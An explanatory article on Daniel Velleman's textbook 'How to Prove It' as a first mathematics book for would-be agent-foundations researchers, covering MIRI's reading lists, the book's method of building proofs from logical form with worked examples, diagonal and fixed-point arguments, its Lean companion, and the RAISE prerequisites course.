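# Velleman's "How to Prove It" as a first mathematics book for agent-foundations research

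## Why agent-foundations newcomers are sent to a book on proofs

*How to Prove It: A Structured Approach*, a textbook by the mathematician Daniel Velleman, teaches beginners to read and write proofs. A proof is an argument that derives a statement from definitions and accepted statements by steps a reader can check. The book's usual readers are students moving from calculus to abstract mathematics. Cambridge University Press published the first edition in 1994 and the third in 2019.

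A smaller group of readers wants to do agent-foundations research, which seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, their reasoning and their goals. This work is meant as groundwork for AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The evidence about these readers is mostly forum posts, reading guides and individual accounts, which can show how some people came to Velleman but not how many did.

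### What the field studies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, named agent foundations and led the research for years. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divides MIRI's agenda into three parts: designing agents that are highly reliable, designing agents that tolerate their makers' errors, and specifying what the agents should value. Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a wiki page on MIRI's terminology, suggests that some people now use the name only for the first part.

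Agent-foundations problems are easy to state but odd to think about. In one, an agent is a deterministic program running inside a world that is also a deterministic program. To choose well, the agent should compare what would happen under each possible action, but it will output exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. In another, a reasoner knows exactly how a machine works but lacks the time to deduce where a ball dropped into it will come out. Standard probability theory can't represent that kind of ignorance, because it assumes a reasoner already knows every consequence of what they know.

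Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, gives both examples and says that nobody could solve such problems even in simplified settings with unlimited computing power. That is why the research "looks much more like pure mathematics than software engineering". Researchers need to define what a correct answer would be before they can test for one by experiment. Soares has compared this to computer chess in 1950, when Claude Shannon described an algorithm for perfect play that no machine could run, roughly half a century before a program beat the world champion. Critics replied that practical constraints often make a problem easier, and that an idealised solution may never lead to a working one. Either way, the papers a newcomer has to read consist of definitions and theorems.

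A result about the Prisoner's Dilemma shows what reading agent-foundations papers involves. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. When two copies of this program meet, the rule seems circular, because each program's choice depends on the other's.

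A theorem of the logician Martin Löb breaks the circle. Fix a formal system strong enough to do arithmetic and to reason about programs. Write $P$ for "both programs cooperate" and $\square P$ for "the system contains a proof of $P$". Löb's theorem says:

$$\text{if the system proves } \square P \to P, \text{ then the system proves } P.$$

The programs satisfy the condition because a proof that both cooperate would give each program a proof that the other cooperates, and by its rule it would then cooperate. So $\square P \to P$ is true, and the system can prove it from the source code alone. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove $P$. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both do. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists (unless the system proves falsehoods), so the program defects and cannot be exploited.

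The result comes from *Robust cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Barasz and colleagues. According to Soares's summary, basing the choice on proofs prevents an infinite regress, and how any two such agents will treat each other can be computed in quadratic time, meaning that the work grows only with the square of the problem's size.

The argument is short, but it depends on the differences between "$P$", "there is a proof of $P$" and "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$". A reader who confuses them will find the conclusion either obvious or absurd. Students get little practice at distinguishing such statements in school mathematics or in a calculus course, where the task is mostly to compute an answer.

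### The book and its intended reader

Velleman wrote for people in roughly that position. Gasarch, in *The Book Review Column*, a series of reviews for computer scientists, introduces the book as a guide for students who have had calculus. It is an introduction-to-proofs book, a type that universities use before or alongside a first course in abstract mathematics. Its particular method is to work out what a proof of a statement could look like from the statement's logical form, which is its pattern of "and", "or", "not", "if ... then", "for all" and "there exists".

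In *How to Prove It by Daniel Velleman*, Hartl (2024) calls Velleman's book a standard text that anyone looking for an introduction to proofs will come across. Hartl, who worked from the third edition while learning mathematics alone, recommends it for self-study and for mathematics majors. But Hartl thinks the exercises make it hard enough that it would probably work best in an honors version of a proofs course.

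### The reading lists

Louie Helm, who then worked at MIRI, wrote its first advice to would-be researchers on what to study. Helm wrote *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* for people interested in "Friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI, and argued that the subject was mostly a mathematics problem rather than a programming one. The list covers 22 subjects, including quantum computing, parallel computing, numerical analysis and cognitive science, with matching courses at four universities, online courses, and textbooks for people studying alone. Set theory, the theory of collections of objects and what can be built from them, comes sixth, and Helm describes it as "Like learning how to read in mathematics."

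None of the 22 headings is for proofs. Helm seems to have expected readers to learn proof-writing along the way, in discrete mathematics or set theory. A commenter questioned choosing harder textbooks because the audience would be very bright, and guessed that bright people also learn more if they read easier texts first. People later made a similar case for Velleman.

In November 2014, MIRI (2014) announced that a guide by Nate Soares, one of its researchers, had replaced Helm's list. Soares had learned much of the material from Helm's list, which included subjects that looked useful or somewhat relevant. He kept only those "directly necessary" to understanding MIRI's active research, and dropped functional programming, quantum computing and parallel computing. He also dropped the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which annoyed at least one programmer, but he later put it back.

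The guide's first section, "The Basics", starts with set theory. Soares calls set theory "a great place to begin" because most modern mathematics, including the guide's own textbooks and papers, is formalised in it. He says readers may take the basics in any order and should skip what they know. They should not "grind away for the sake of grinding away", and anyone who dislikes a recommended textbook should find a better one or do without.

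### Why the first step is hard

The set theory textbook is Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory* (1960), which covers 25 topics in about a hundred pages. Soares, whose forum handle is So8res, had reviewed it on the forum LessWrong while working through Helm's list. In *Book Review* (So8res, 2013), Soares found it dense but not difficult, and liked that it "gives you information and gets out of your way". Soares already knew some analysis, group theory and type theory, so the concepts "were hardly new". The review also warned that the value of a mathematics textbook depends heavily on the reader's background.

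One of Soares's complaints points to the trouble for everyone else. Halmos writes the proofs in English and never uses the symbols ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). Mathematicians generally prefer it that way, as a commenter explained under the review. But it means that the reader has to find the logical structure inside the prose. Take the axiom of unions, which comes on page 12. Given any collection of sets, the axiom provides a set whose members include everything found in one or more of them. Written out, with $C$ for the collection and $U$ for the new set, it becomes

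$$\forall C\ \exists U\ \forall x\ \big(\exists X\,(x \in X \text{ and } X \in C) \to x \in U\big).$$

The sentence contains four quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists" phrases), and their order matters. If "there exists $U$" came before "for every $C$", the axiom would mean that a single set works for all collections, which is a much stronger claim. Practised readers see this easily, but a beginner may not notice that the order makes a difference.

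Ordinary words cause similar trouble. An exercise may ask for a proof that some set is "the smallest set" with a certain property. The proof must show that the set has the property and that it is a subset of every set that has the property. To a newcomer who doesn't know this convention, the exercise sounds like a question about size, and they can't begin it, however clever they are. Halmos introduces the logic behind all this on pages 6 and 7, while Velleman spends about sixty pages on it.

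Soares guessed that Halmos would suit someone who had taken the standard college calculus courses and knew no set theory. Accounts from later readers on LessWrong suggest this may have been optimistic. One reader, whose university courses had mostly covered continuous mathematics, taught as a tool for engineers, found the book very difficult at times but four months later was increasingly glad to have read it. Another, a software developer with about two months of university mathematics, spent at least as much time on other sources as on Halmos and broke off twice to finish other books. The exercises felt impossible with the tools the book provided, so the developer postponed them and ordered some books on proofs. The developer thought MIRI should replace Halmos in the guide with another introduction.

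A third reader finished in just over a week but spent three hours on the proof of Zorn's lemma, the result that if every chain in a partially ordered set has an upper bound, the set has a maximal element. The difficulty may lie more with Halmos than with the reader, since a commenter on So8res's review also called that proof the trickiest part. The reader also worried about how to tell, without a mathematics degree or a teacher, whether their own proofs were rigorous enough. Some had seemed short and easy until Halmos's version showed what they left out.

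These are only a few readers, and unlike most, they chose to write about their reading. Still, the two with the weakest preparation in proof struggled more with the book's language and exercises than with the idea of a set, and an introduction-to-proofs book is meant to help with those difficulties.

### Did MIRI recommend Velleman?

MIRI's research guide apparently never included Velleman's book. The guide sorts its books by subject, and proof-writing is not one of the subjects. A Goodreads list titled *A Guide to MIRI's Research* has 19 books, and Velleman's is not among them. Goodreads users compile such lists, so this is not MIRI's own record, but the books closely match the guide's subjects, from Halmos for set theory to Christel Baier's *Principles of Model Checking* for program verification. Later revisions of the guide added textbooks on statistics and machine learning and changed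 the one on discrete mathematics, but none added Velleman.

Of the books in the guide, the discrete mathematics textbook comes closest to teaching proof. The guide originally recommended Kenneth Rosen's textbook, but switched to *Mathematics for Computer Science* after a reader argued for the change in *Book review mathematics for computer science*. In the discussion, another reader credited Rosen's book with teaching them how to write a proof when they lacked mathematical experience. But the guide lists discrete mathematics under "Other Tools", among subjects it calls "not necessary" for understanding MIRI's active research. A newcomer who works through the guide in order therefore reaches Halmos well before any book that explains how to do his exercises.

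RAISE's *AI safety prerequisites course revamp and new lessons* describes an online course in mathematics related to MIRI's research that volunteers began building in 2018. The course starts with basic logic before moving on to set theory and computability. The first level originally had 45 pages of reading, which could take someone new to logic ten hours, and RAISE split it into smaller parts.

Velleman's book seems to have reached these readers by word of mouth. When the reader who had struggled with Zorn's lemma asked how to judge their own proofs, another self-taught student on the forum suggested *How to Prove It*, which that student had used, or Richard Hammack's *Book of Proof* as an alternative covering much the same material. The guide allowed for such suggestions by letting readers swap textbooks.

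MIRI no longer treats the guide as the main route into its research. A March 2019 note at the top of Soares's page directs people with a computing background to workshops and engineering jobs, which require no prior knowledge of the research. For those curious about the problems, it recommends "Embedded Agency", an introduction to agent foundations, and a general field guide, along with exercises on fixed-point theorems for anyone who wants problems to work on. By June 2022 the workshops had stopped, at least for the time being, and MIRI was hiring less. A second note recommends the field guide again, together with an essay on becoming an independent researcher and a series of conversations from late 2021. The old reading list, which still begins with set theory, remains below the notes, "only lightly updated since 2015".

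## How the book teaches a reader to build a proof

In *How to Prove It*, Velleman (2019) writes that students often struggle with their first proofs because they don't know the "rules of the game". Many have seen proofs only in school geometry, as numbered lists of statements and reasons. Velleman finds that format too restrictive and compares it to early programming languages, which treated a program as a numbered list of instructions. Programmers later moved to "structured programming", which builds programs from a few constructs that can be nested, such as loops and if-else branches. Velleman calls the book's approach "structured proving".

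Proofs have constructs similar to those in programs. To prove "if $P$ then $Q$", a writer supposes $P$, derives $Q$, and then drops the supposition. "Suppose $P$" therefore opens a block that a later sentence has to close, and the steps in between may depend on $P$. Beginners who use it as an isolated step make the same kind of mistake as a programmer who opens a loop and never ends it. To prove "for all $x$, if $P(x)$ then $Q(x)$", the writer takes an arbitrary $x$, supposes $P(x)$, and proves $Q(x)$, which nests this construct inside another one.

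### Givens and goal

The work starts on scratch paper. The reader writes out the statement's logical form, expanding definitions along the way. "$A$ is a subset of $B$", for instance, becomes "for all $x$, if $x \in A$ then $x \in B$". Then the reader makes two lists. The givens are what the reader knows or may assume at that point in the proof, and the goal is what remains to be shown. The lists change with each move, and the form of the goal or of a given suggests the next one. Velleman's short online *A Guide to Proof Strategies* sets out the moves:

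| Form | If it is the goal | If it is a given |
|---|---|---|
| if $P$ then $Q$ | Assume $P$ and prove $Q$, or assume $Q$ is false and prove that $P$ is false | From $P$, conclude $Q$; from the falsity of $Q$, conclude that $P$ is false |
| for all $x$, $P(x)$ | Take an arbitrary $x$ and prove $P(x)$ | Plug in any object $a$ and conclude $P(a)$ |
| there exists $x$ with $P(x)$ | Produce a particular $x$ and prove $P(x)$ for it | Introduce a new name, $x_0$, for an object with $P(x_0)$ |
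| $P$ and $Q$ | Prove each separately | Treat it as two givens |
| $P$ or $Q$ | Assume $P$ is false and prove $Q$, or split into cases and prove one of the two in each | Prove the goal in the case where $P$ is true and again in the case where $Q$ is true |
| not $P$ | Re-express it as a positive statement, or assume $P$ and derive a contradiction | Re-express it, or, in a proof by contradiction, try to prove $P$ |

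A statement "$P$ if and only if $Q$" counts as two "if ... then" statements, one in each direction.

To prove "if $P$ then $Q$", a writer may assume $P$ and prove $Q$, because the statement is false only when $P$ is true and $Q$ is false. The second option is to prove the contrapositive, which rules out the same case by assuming $Q$ is false and proving $P$ is false. This helps when the assumption that $Q$ is false is easier to work with. For example, to prove "if $n^2$ is even, then $n$ is even", a writer could start from $n^2 = 2k$, but it isn't immediately clear what that implies about $n$. If $n$ is odd, however, then $n = 2k+1$ for some integer $k$, so $n^2 = 2(2k^2+2k)+1$, which is odd.

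Negative statements are usually worth re-expressing for a similar reason. "Not every $x$ has the property" is hard to use, while "some $x$ lacks the property" gives you an object to reason about. That object needs a name that the proof isn't already using. Otherwise, someone who knows that some number is even and some number is odd could call both $n$ and "prove" that $n$ is even and odd.

The moves also have a sensible order. In *How To Prove It With Lean* (2023), a companion to the textbook, Velleman advises using a "there exists" given immediately, because it brings a new object into the proof. A "for all" given may have to wait until there is an object to plug into it. Stanford also teaches this method to computer science students, using a very similar table with one column for what to do when assuming a statement and another for what to do when proving it.

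### A proof worked in full

Let $F$ be a family of sets, meaning a set whose members are sets, and let $B$ be a set. The union of $F$, written $\bigcup F$, contains everything that belongs to at least one set in $F$. The claim is that if every set in $F$ is a subset of $B$, then so is $\bigcup F$.

| Move | Givens afterwards | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Write out the logical form | None | If (for all $A$, if $A \in F$ then $A \subseteq B$), then $\bigcup F \subseteq B$ |
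| Assume the "if" part | For all $A$, if $A \in F$ then $A \subseteq B$ | $\bigcup F \subseteq B$, or "for all $x$, if $x \in \bigcup F$ then $x \in B$" |
| Take an arbitrary $x$ and assume $x \in \bigcup F$ | The same, and $x \in \bigcup F$ | $x \in B$ |
| Expand the definition of union and name the set it provides | The same, and $A_0 \in F$, $x \in A_0$ | $x \in B$ |
| Plug $A_0$ into the first given | The same, and $A_0 \subseteq B$ | $x \in B$ |
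| Plug $x$ into the definition of $A_0 \subseteq B$ | The same, and $x \in B$ | Reached |

After the third row, the goal "$x \in B$" can't be broken down any further, so the reader turns to the givens. The first begins with "for all $A$", but the reader doesn't yet have a set in $F$ to plug in. The second expands to "there exists a set $A$ in $F$ with $x \in A$", so the reader calls that set $A_0$ and plugs it into the first given, which leads directly to the goal.

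The last step is to turn the scratch work into prose:

*Suppose every set in $F$ is a subset of $B$. Let $x$ be an arbitrary element of $\bigcup F$. By the definition of union, there is a set $A_0$ in $F$ with $x \in A_0$. Since $A_0 \in F$, our assumption gives $A_0 \subseteq B$, and therefore $x \in B$. Since $x$ was arbitrary, $\bigcup F \subseteq B$.*

Many beginners would have written that the sets in $F$ all fit inside $B$, so of course their union does too. Stanford's *Guide to Proofs on Sets* describes talking about sets as wholes, instead of following one arbitrary element, as by far the most common mistake in such proofs. The intuition is correct here, but it only repeats the claim.

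Velleman's Example 3.3.5 proves the converse, that if $\bigcup F \subseteq B$ then every set in $F$ is a subset of $B$. The proof is much the same until the reader has an arbitrary set $x$ in $F$ and an arbitrary element $y$ of $x$, and has to show that $y \in \bigcup F$. This is a "there exists" goal, so the reader must produce a set in $F$ that contains $y$. The givens already include such a set, $x$. In harder proofs, finding the right object can take most of the effort.

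### The eight chapters

The first two chapters, "Sentential Logic" and "Quantificational Logic", cover the connectives, the quantifiers and basic operations on sets. Chapter 3, "Proofs", teaches proof techniques one logical form at a time. Velleman chose its examples mostly for their structure and admits that many of the early ones are rather trivial. Chapter 4 covers relations, including orderings, and Chapter 5 covers functions. Chapter 6 teaches mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every natural number by proving it for 0 and showing that if it holds for $n$, it also holds for $n+1$. Chapter 7, new in the third edition, introduces number theory and ends with public-key cryptography. Chapter 8 compares the sizes of infinite sets. Every section has exercises, and an appendix of more than fifty pages gives solutions or hints for some of them.

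Velleman expects readers to be ready for more substantial mathematics after Chapter 6. Someone who plans to read Halmos's set theory most needs Chapters 1 to 3, which teach them to read the quantified statements that Halmos writes in English. Chapters 4 and 5 introduce relations and functions more slowly than Halmos does. These chapters can be useful even to people who think they know the material. Hartl, for example, had used functions for years without really knowing what they were. Velleman defines a function from $A$ to $B$ as a set of ordered pairs that matches each element of $A$ with exactly one element of $B$.

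Readers also need Chapter 6 for computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, which defines many functions by recursion and proves facts about them by induction. The first two sections of Chapter 8, on countable and uncountable sets, matter for it too. Probability theory also uses countable sets, because its axioms include a rule for adding the probabilities of countably many mutually exclusive events. It requires limits and infinite series as well, but none of the eight chapters is about those. Chapter 7 can usually wait, although logicians use the prime factorisation it covers to code formulas as numbers.

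### From Cantor's theorem to fixed points

In Chapter 8, Velleman proves a case of a theorem of Georg Cantor that is a good test of how widely his method applies. The theorem is that no function from a set $A$ to its power set, the set of all subsets of $A$, is onto. In other words, for every such function $f$, there is a subset of $A$ that is not equal to $f(a)$ for any $a$ in $A$. Velleman takes $A$ to be the set of positive integers, but the argument works for any set.

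The goal is a negative statement, so assume that some $f$ is onto and look for a contradiction. The new given says that for every subset $S$ of $A$, there exists an $a$ in $A$ with $f(a) = S$. The next move is to plug in a subset, but the form of the statement gives no hint which one. Cantor's choice was

$$D = \{a \in A : a \notin f(a)\}.$$

Because $f$ is onto, there is a $d$ in $A$ with $f(d) = D$. If $d \in D$, then $d \notin f(d)$ by the definition of $D$, so $d \notin D$ because $f(d) = D$. If $d \notin D$, then $d \notin f(d)$, so $d \in D$ by the same definition. Both cases end in a contradiction, so $f$ cannot be onto. The moves supply every step except the choice of $D$, a strategy Velleman calls "tricky".

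A small example shows where $D$ comes from. Let $A = \{1, 2, 3\}$, with $f(1) = \{1, 2\}$, $f(2) = \{3\}$ and $f(3) = \{3\}$. Write 1 where a set contains the number at the top of the column and 0 where it doesn't:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f(1)$ | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| $f(2)$ | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| $f(3)$ | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| $D$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The row for $D$ reverses each entry on the diagonal (in bold), so it differs from every row above it in at least one place. Proofs built this way are called diagonal arguments.

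In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere restated the pattern as a theorem about fixed points, inputs that a function leaves unchanged. The rows of the table are functions from $A$ to $\{0, 1\}$. If any set $B$ replaces $\{0, 1\}$, then $f(a)$ is a function from $A$ to $B$, and $f(a)(x)$ is its value at $x$. For sets, the theorem is that if $f$ maps $A$ onto the set of all functions from $A$ to $B$, then every function $g$ from $B$ to $B$ has a fixed point.

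To find it, apply $g$ along the diagonal:

$$h(a) = g(f(a)(a)).$$

This $h$ is a function from $A$ to $B$, so $h = f(d)$ for some $d$. Evaluating both at $d$ gives

$$f(d)(d) = h(d) = g(f(d)(d)),$$

and $f(d)(d)$ is the fixed point. For Cantor's theorem, take $B = \{0, 1\}$ and let $g$ swap 0 and 1. Then $h$ is the row for $D$. Since $g$ has no fixed point, $f$ cannot have been onto.

For ordinary sets, the theorem can only rule things out in this way. Higuchi (2025) shows in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that the theorem's condition holds only if $A$ is non-empty and $B$ has exactly one element. If $B$ has two elements, $b_0$ and $b_1$, the function that sends $b_0$ to $b_1$ and everything else to $b_0$ has no fixed point. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) likewise concludes that for sets the theorem has to be read as its contrapositive.

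The theorem produces actual fixed points in settings that allow fewer functions. In Higuchi's example, the inputs and outputs are sets of natural numbers, and each set also serves as a list of instructions, such as "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". Under these rules, adding numbers to the input never removes any from the output. This excludes the function that swaps a set's members and non-members, and every remaining function has a fixed point.

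Computability theory uses the same diagonal argument. Suppose all programs are numbered and some program $H$ can determine, for any $e$ and $x$, whether program $e$ eventually halts on input $x$. Then someone could write a program $p$ that takes a number $n$ and uses $H$ to find out whether program $n$ halts on input $n$. Program $p$ loops forever if it does and halts if it doesn't. This means that $p$ halts on its own number exactly when it doesn't halt on that number, which is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist.

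Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem uses the diagonal constructively. Let $f$ be any computable function that maps each program number to a program number. The theorem states that some program $e$ computes the same thing as program $f(e)$. To prove this, let $q(x)$ be the number of a program that, on input $y$, first runs program $x$ on input $x$ and, if the result is a number $v$, then runs program $v$ on $y$. The function $f(q(x))$ is computable, so some program $b$ computes it. Set $e = q(b)$. On input $y$, program $e$ runs $b$ on $b$, which yields $f(q(b)) = f(e)$, and then runs program $f(e)$ on $y$.

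The numbers $e$ and $f(e)$ may differ. For example, Higuchi notes that programs $e$ and $e+1$ compute the same function for some $e$, even though no number equals its own successor. The theorem also gives a program that outputs its own number. Higuchi warns that these results don't follow from just substituting programs into the theorem about sets, because programs can run forever and the proof has to allow for that.

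Logic has a version too. For any property of numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence $G$ such that the system proves "$G$ is true if and only if the code number of $G$ has the property". Löb's theorem makes the two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its usual proof starts from such a sentence. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives Cantor's theorem, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and several results on computability from one scheme based on Lawvere's. A reader who can follow the role of $D$ in Cantor's proof therefore has a good start on understanding much of the logic that agent-foundations papers use.

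### What the finished proofs leave out

Velleman often prints the scratch work first and then a finished proof that doesn't mention it. Sarker (2026), in study notes also titled *How to Prove It*, makes it a rule to keep the givens and goals separate from the proof. The prose version of the union proof follows this rule and doesn't explain why anyone would think of naming $A_0$.

Hartl calls leaving out the motivation "a terrible practice", though a common one among mathematicians, and is disappointed that Velleman passes it on. Hartl also complains that the proofs often omit the reasons for their steps. A search of the book found "clearly" 105 times, "clear" another 56 times and "obvious" 13 times. In one proof, Velleman takes an $x$ in $C$ and writes that "clearly" $x \in (A \setminus B) \cup C$. "Clearly" makes readers feel stupid if they can't see the reason. Hartl would instead write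 "by definition of union", which gives them something to look up.

A proof can reasonably leave out the motivation. It has to let readers check that a statement is true, and an account of how someone found the proof, including the false starts, can make that harder. Velleman wants students to write in ordinary paragraphs as mathematicians do, and newcomers to agent foundations will have to read such paragraphs in Halmos and in research papers. Readers who want the motivation can often find it just above the proof.

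The missing reasons are still a problem, because someone studying alone has nobody to ask when a step isn't clear. However, Hartl's count comes from a text search, so it may include harmless uses outside proofs, and Velleman does cite the definition of union in Example 3.3.5. Hartl still thinks students who fill in the gaps will come away with a "world-class introduction".

Velleman himself points out one of the gaps. A set is countable if it is finite or if its elements can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Chapter 8 proves that the union of countably many countable sets is countable. Each set in the family has such a list, but the proof needs a function that picks one list for each set. Proving that this function exists requires the axiom of choice, which the textbook uses without comment. Velleman had to fill in this step when he wrote the proof for the proof checker Lean, because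 "Lean won't let us skip anything!"

### Checking proofs by computer

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Velleman's *How To Prove It with Lean* is free to read, share and adapt, and its sections have the same numbers as the textbook's. It gives only summaries of Chapters 1 and 2, and readers should finish Section 3.2 of the textbook before starting on proofs in Lean. They can install Lean or run it in a web browser, where a free account allows 120 hours of use a month.

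Each exercise gives a statement and leaves the proof blank. As the reader types, a panel beside the proof shows what Velleman's textbook calls the givens and the goal. Each move has a command: "assume" adds the "if" part of the goal to the givens, "fix" introduces an arbitrary object, and "obtain" names an object that a "there exists" given provides. If a step doesn't follow, Lean underlines it in red and displays an error message. Using the same name for two objects also produces an error. Velleman's older program, *Proof Designer*, writes outlines of set-theory proofs as the user chooses the moves, and the textbook marks exercises that suit it.

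For someone working alone, the main benefit is being able to check whether a proof is complete, which worried one of the readers of Halmos. If Lean accepts it, no step is missing. The reader first has to learn the notation, which takes up much of the companion. Velleman also uses a customised version of Lean that stays closer to the textbook, so anyone who moves on to standard Lean has to learn replacements for several commands, which an appendix lists. The companion omits some of the textbook's material, including the early proofs that use algebra and the proof that the real numbers are uncountable. Lean checks only its own code, so a reader who wants to know whether the same proof is clear in English still has to show it to someone.

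## How people study from the book and what they gain

Few people have described using Velleman's book to prepare for agent foundations. Some of the most useful accounts are in the LessWrong post *Towards Proof Writing as a Skill In Itself* and its comments. A Northwestern University student wrote the post while reading Halmos for the MIRI research guide.

### Learning to write proofs first

The student had earlier dropped a graph theory course, which relied on proofs. The grades were fine, but the homework took hours, and the student still lost points for small errors in places that had seemed perfect. The student then took a course solely on writing proofs, mostly of trivial statements. It looked like an easy A but wasn't, because even an obvious statement needs a proof that keeps to the definitions and skips no steps. Beginners also have to learn standard tricks, such as splitting "$A$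 if and only if $B$" into two proofs, and to proofread every symbol. The student thought learning all this alongside new concepts would take "forever". After the course, the student found Halmos still dense but very easy to read.

One commenter got about three chapters into Halmos's book before realising that it was written for people who already know how proofs work. The commenter then worked through roughly half of Velleman's *How to Prove It*, went on to linear algebra and real analysis (the rigorous theory behind calculus) at university, and felt more comfortable there than many classmates.

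Another commenter got permission from Rutgers University to skip the proof-writing course and had no trouble with the same two subjects. The commenter thought this was most likely due to earlier reading of popular mathematics and some formal logic classes in the philosophy department. So this commenter had probably already practised much of what Velleman teaches.

People can also learn proof from the harder subjects themselves. In *Becoming Stronger*, TurnTrout, the reader who spent three hours on Zorn's lemma, reviewed books from the MIRI research guide, starting with Halmos and continuing through artificial intelligence, linear algebra, statistics and analysis. TurnTrout still found proofs very hard after the first few books, but thought they were going well about three months later, after doing every exercise in a linear algebra textbook and in Terence Tao's *Analysis I*. This route took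 many exercises, and Tao's book has an appendix on logic that TurnTrout recommends to people new to proofs.

All of these people chose to write about their studies, and someone who gave up on Velleman in Chapter 2 would have had less reason to post. The commenter who felt ahead of classmates might have been ahead anyway, since people who work through half a textbook on their own are unusually motivated. None of the accounts measures whether learning to write proofs led to better research.

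Some evidence with a comparison group comes from a university course on writing proofs, not from a book. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, began offering the course in 2019, and students could take it before real analysis. UMBC's *Teaching them to think* (2025) reports that its mathematicians compared students who had taken the course with students who hadn't. Those with an A in linear algebra, the prerequisite, tended to do well in real analysis either way. Those with a B or C were much more likely to complete real analysis successfully if they had taken the proofs course.

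This fits both commenters' experiences, but the comparison is weakened because students who took the course before it became compulsory may have been more diligent than those who didn't. The course also had teachers, who could tell students when a proof was wrong. The researchers knew of only one other study like theirs, from the 1980s, even though many universities now run such courses.

Teachers of these courses have long made the Northwestern student's argument. *Transitioning to Proof* (2015), whose authors wrote a textbook for such a course, argues that students need time to practise proof when they and their instructor have no "other important agendas". Velleman's trivial early examples serve this purpose, because a reader who already believes a statement can concentrate on how to prove it.

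### RAISE's version of the same step

The volunteers at RAISE tried to organise this preparation for people interested in AI safety. In 2018 they revived a sequence of lessons that Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built in 2015 and then abandoned. *Soon*, the launch post, promised to teach 80% of the relevant concepts with 20% of the material in a bachelor's degree, and said that anyone who finished should be able to understand most work in AI safety. When a reader asked whether that included machine learning, one of the course's makers replied that it did not yet, because his own background was in the foundations of mathematics.

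According to *Fundamentals of Formalisation level 1*, students had to translate informal arguments into formal logic and judge their validity to pass the first level. They also had to explain in ordinary words how to prove statements of the form "if ... then", "and", "or" and "not". Those who thought they already knew this could go straight to the challenges at the end.

For this part, RAISE used two free texts instead of Velleman's book, the logic textbook *forall x* and Michael Hutchings's *Introduction to Mathematical Arguments*. Students were to print a table from Hutchings's notes and keep it at hand. Much like Velleman's table of moves, it lists ways to prove, use and negate each kind of statement. For set theory, the course replaced Halmos with a longer textbook by Karel Hrbacek and Thomas Jech. For computability, it used *Computability and Logic* by George Boolos, John Burgess and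 Richard Jeffrey. The full curriculum had 20 levels and ended with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. RAISE put 13 of the levels online.

RAISE tested the course in April 2019 and got no positive result, but the test couldn't show whether the lessons worked. *Our plan for 2019-2020* attributes that result to the design of the test. There were few participants, their results varied widely, and nobody had measured what they knew beforehand. RAISE's software also couldn't show how much people used the course.

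The project stopped that June. According to the *RAISE post-mortem*, a major AI safety research organisation had declined to keep funding it, and the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down an application. The founder was also tired and had come to see the project as less important. One critic, answering *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*, wrote that its makers seemed to have no alignment research experience and lacked the technical background they were trying to teach. The critic thought this led them to teach the obvious things instead of the useful ones.

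In 2021, the founder added that RAISE should have used existing materials instead of creating its own. The prerequisites course largely did this, since most of its lessons assigned pages and exercises from published textbooks. That makes the course easy for someone studying alone to copy. RAISE published the whole curriculum in July 2019, and a reader could use Velleman instead of the two logic texts for most of the work on proof.

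### Finding the logic in a sentence

In 1994, Robert Moore studied what students found difficult in one university course on the transition to proof. *Scaffold Write Debug* (2026) summarises the difficulties he found as understanding the concepts, using mathematical language and notation, and getting started on a proof. A student may follow every step of an instructor's proof and still not know how to begin one alone. Velleman's method mostly addresses notation and getting started. It can't give a reader a feel for a concept such as convergence, which takes examples and time.

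Velleman starts by writing out a statement's logical form, which is harder than many teachers assume. In *Unpacking the Logic of Mathematical Statements*, Selden and Selden (1995) tested 61 students in six small classes of an introductory proof course. The students had to "unpack" informal statements by rewriting them to show their full logical structure. For example, "a function is continuous whenever it is differentiable" becomes "for every function $f$, if $f$ is differentiable, then $f$ is continuous". The students succeeded in 8.5% of attempts with simplified calculus statements and 5% of attempts with statements from actual calculus textbooks.

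This matters because the logical form determines the outline of a proof, which Selden and Selden call a proof framework. Take the claim that $x^2$ approaches 9 as $x$ approaches 3. Unpacked, it says

$$\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is a } \delta > 0 \text{ such that for every } x,\ \text{if } 0 < |x-3| < \delta \text{ then } |x^2-9| < \varepsilon.$$

Its framework is:

*Let $\varepsilon$ be a number greater than 0. Let $\delta = \ldots$, so $\delta > 0$. Let $x$ be a number, and suppose $0 < |x-3| < \delta$. ... Therefore $|x^2-9| < \varepsilon$.*

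A student can write this much without knowing what absolute value means. The order of the quantifiers also shows that $\delta$ may depend on $\varepsilon$ but not on $x$, because the proof chooses $\delta$ before $x$ appears. Filling the gaps takes some algebra. One choice that works is to let $\delta$ be the smaller of 1 and $\varepsilon/7$. Then $x$ lies between 2 and 4, so $|x+3| < 7$, and

$$|x^2-9| = |x-3|\,|x+3| < \frac{\varepsilon}{7} \cdot 7 = \varepsilon.$$

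Velleman's moves produce the framework, while the choice of $\delta$ comes from working backwards from the inequality.

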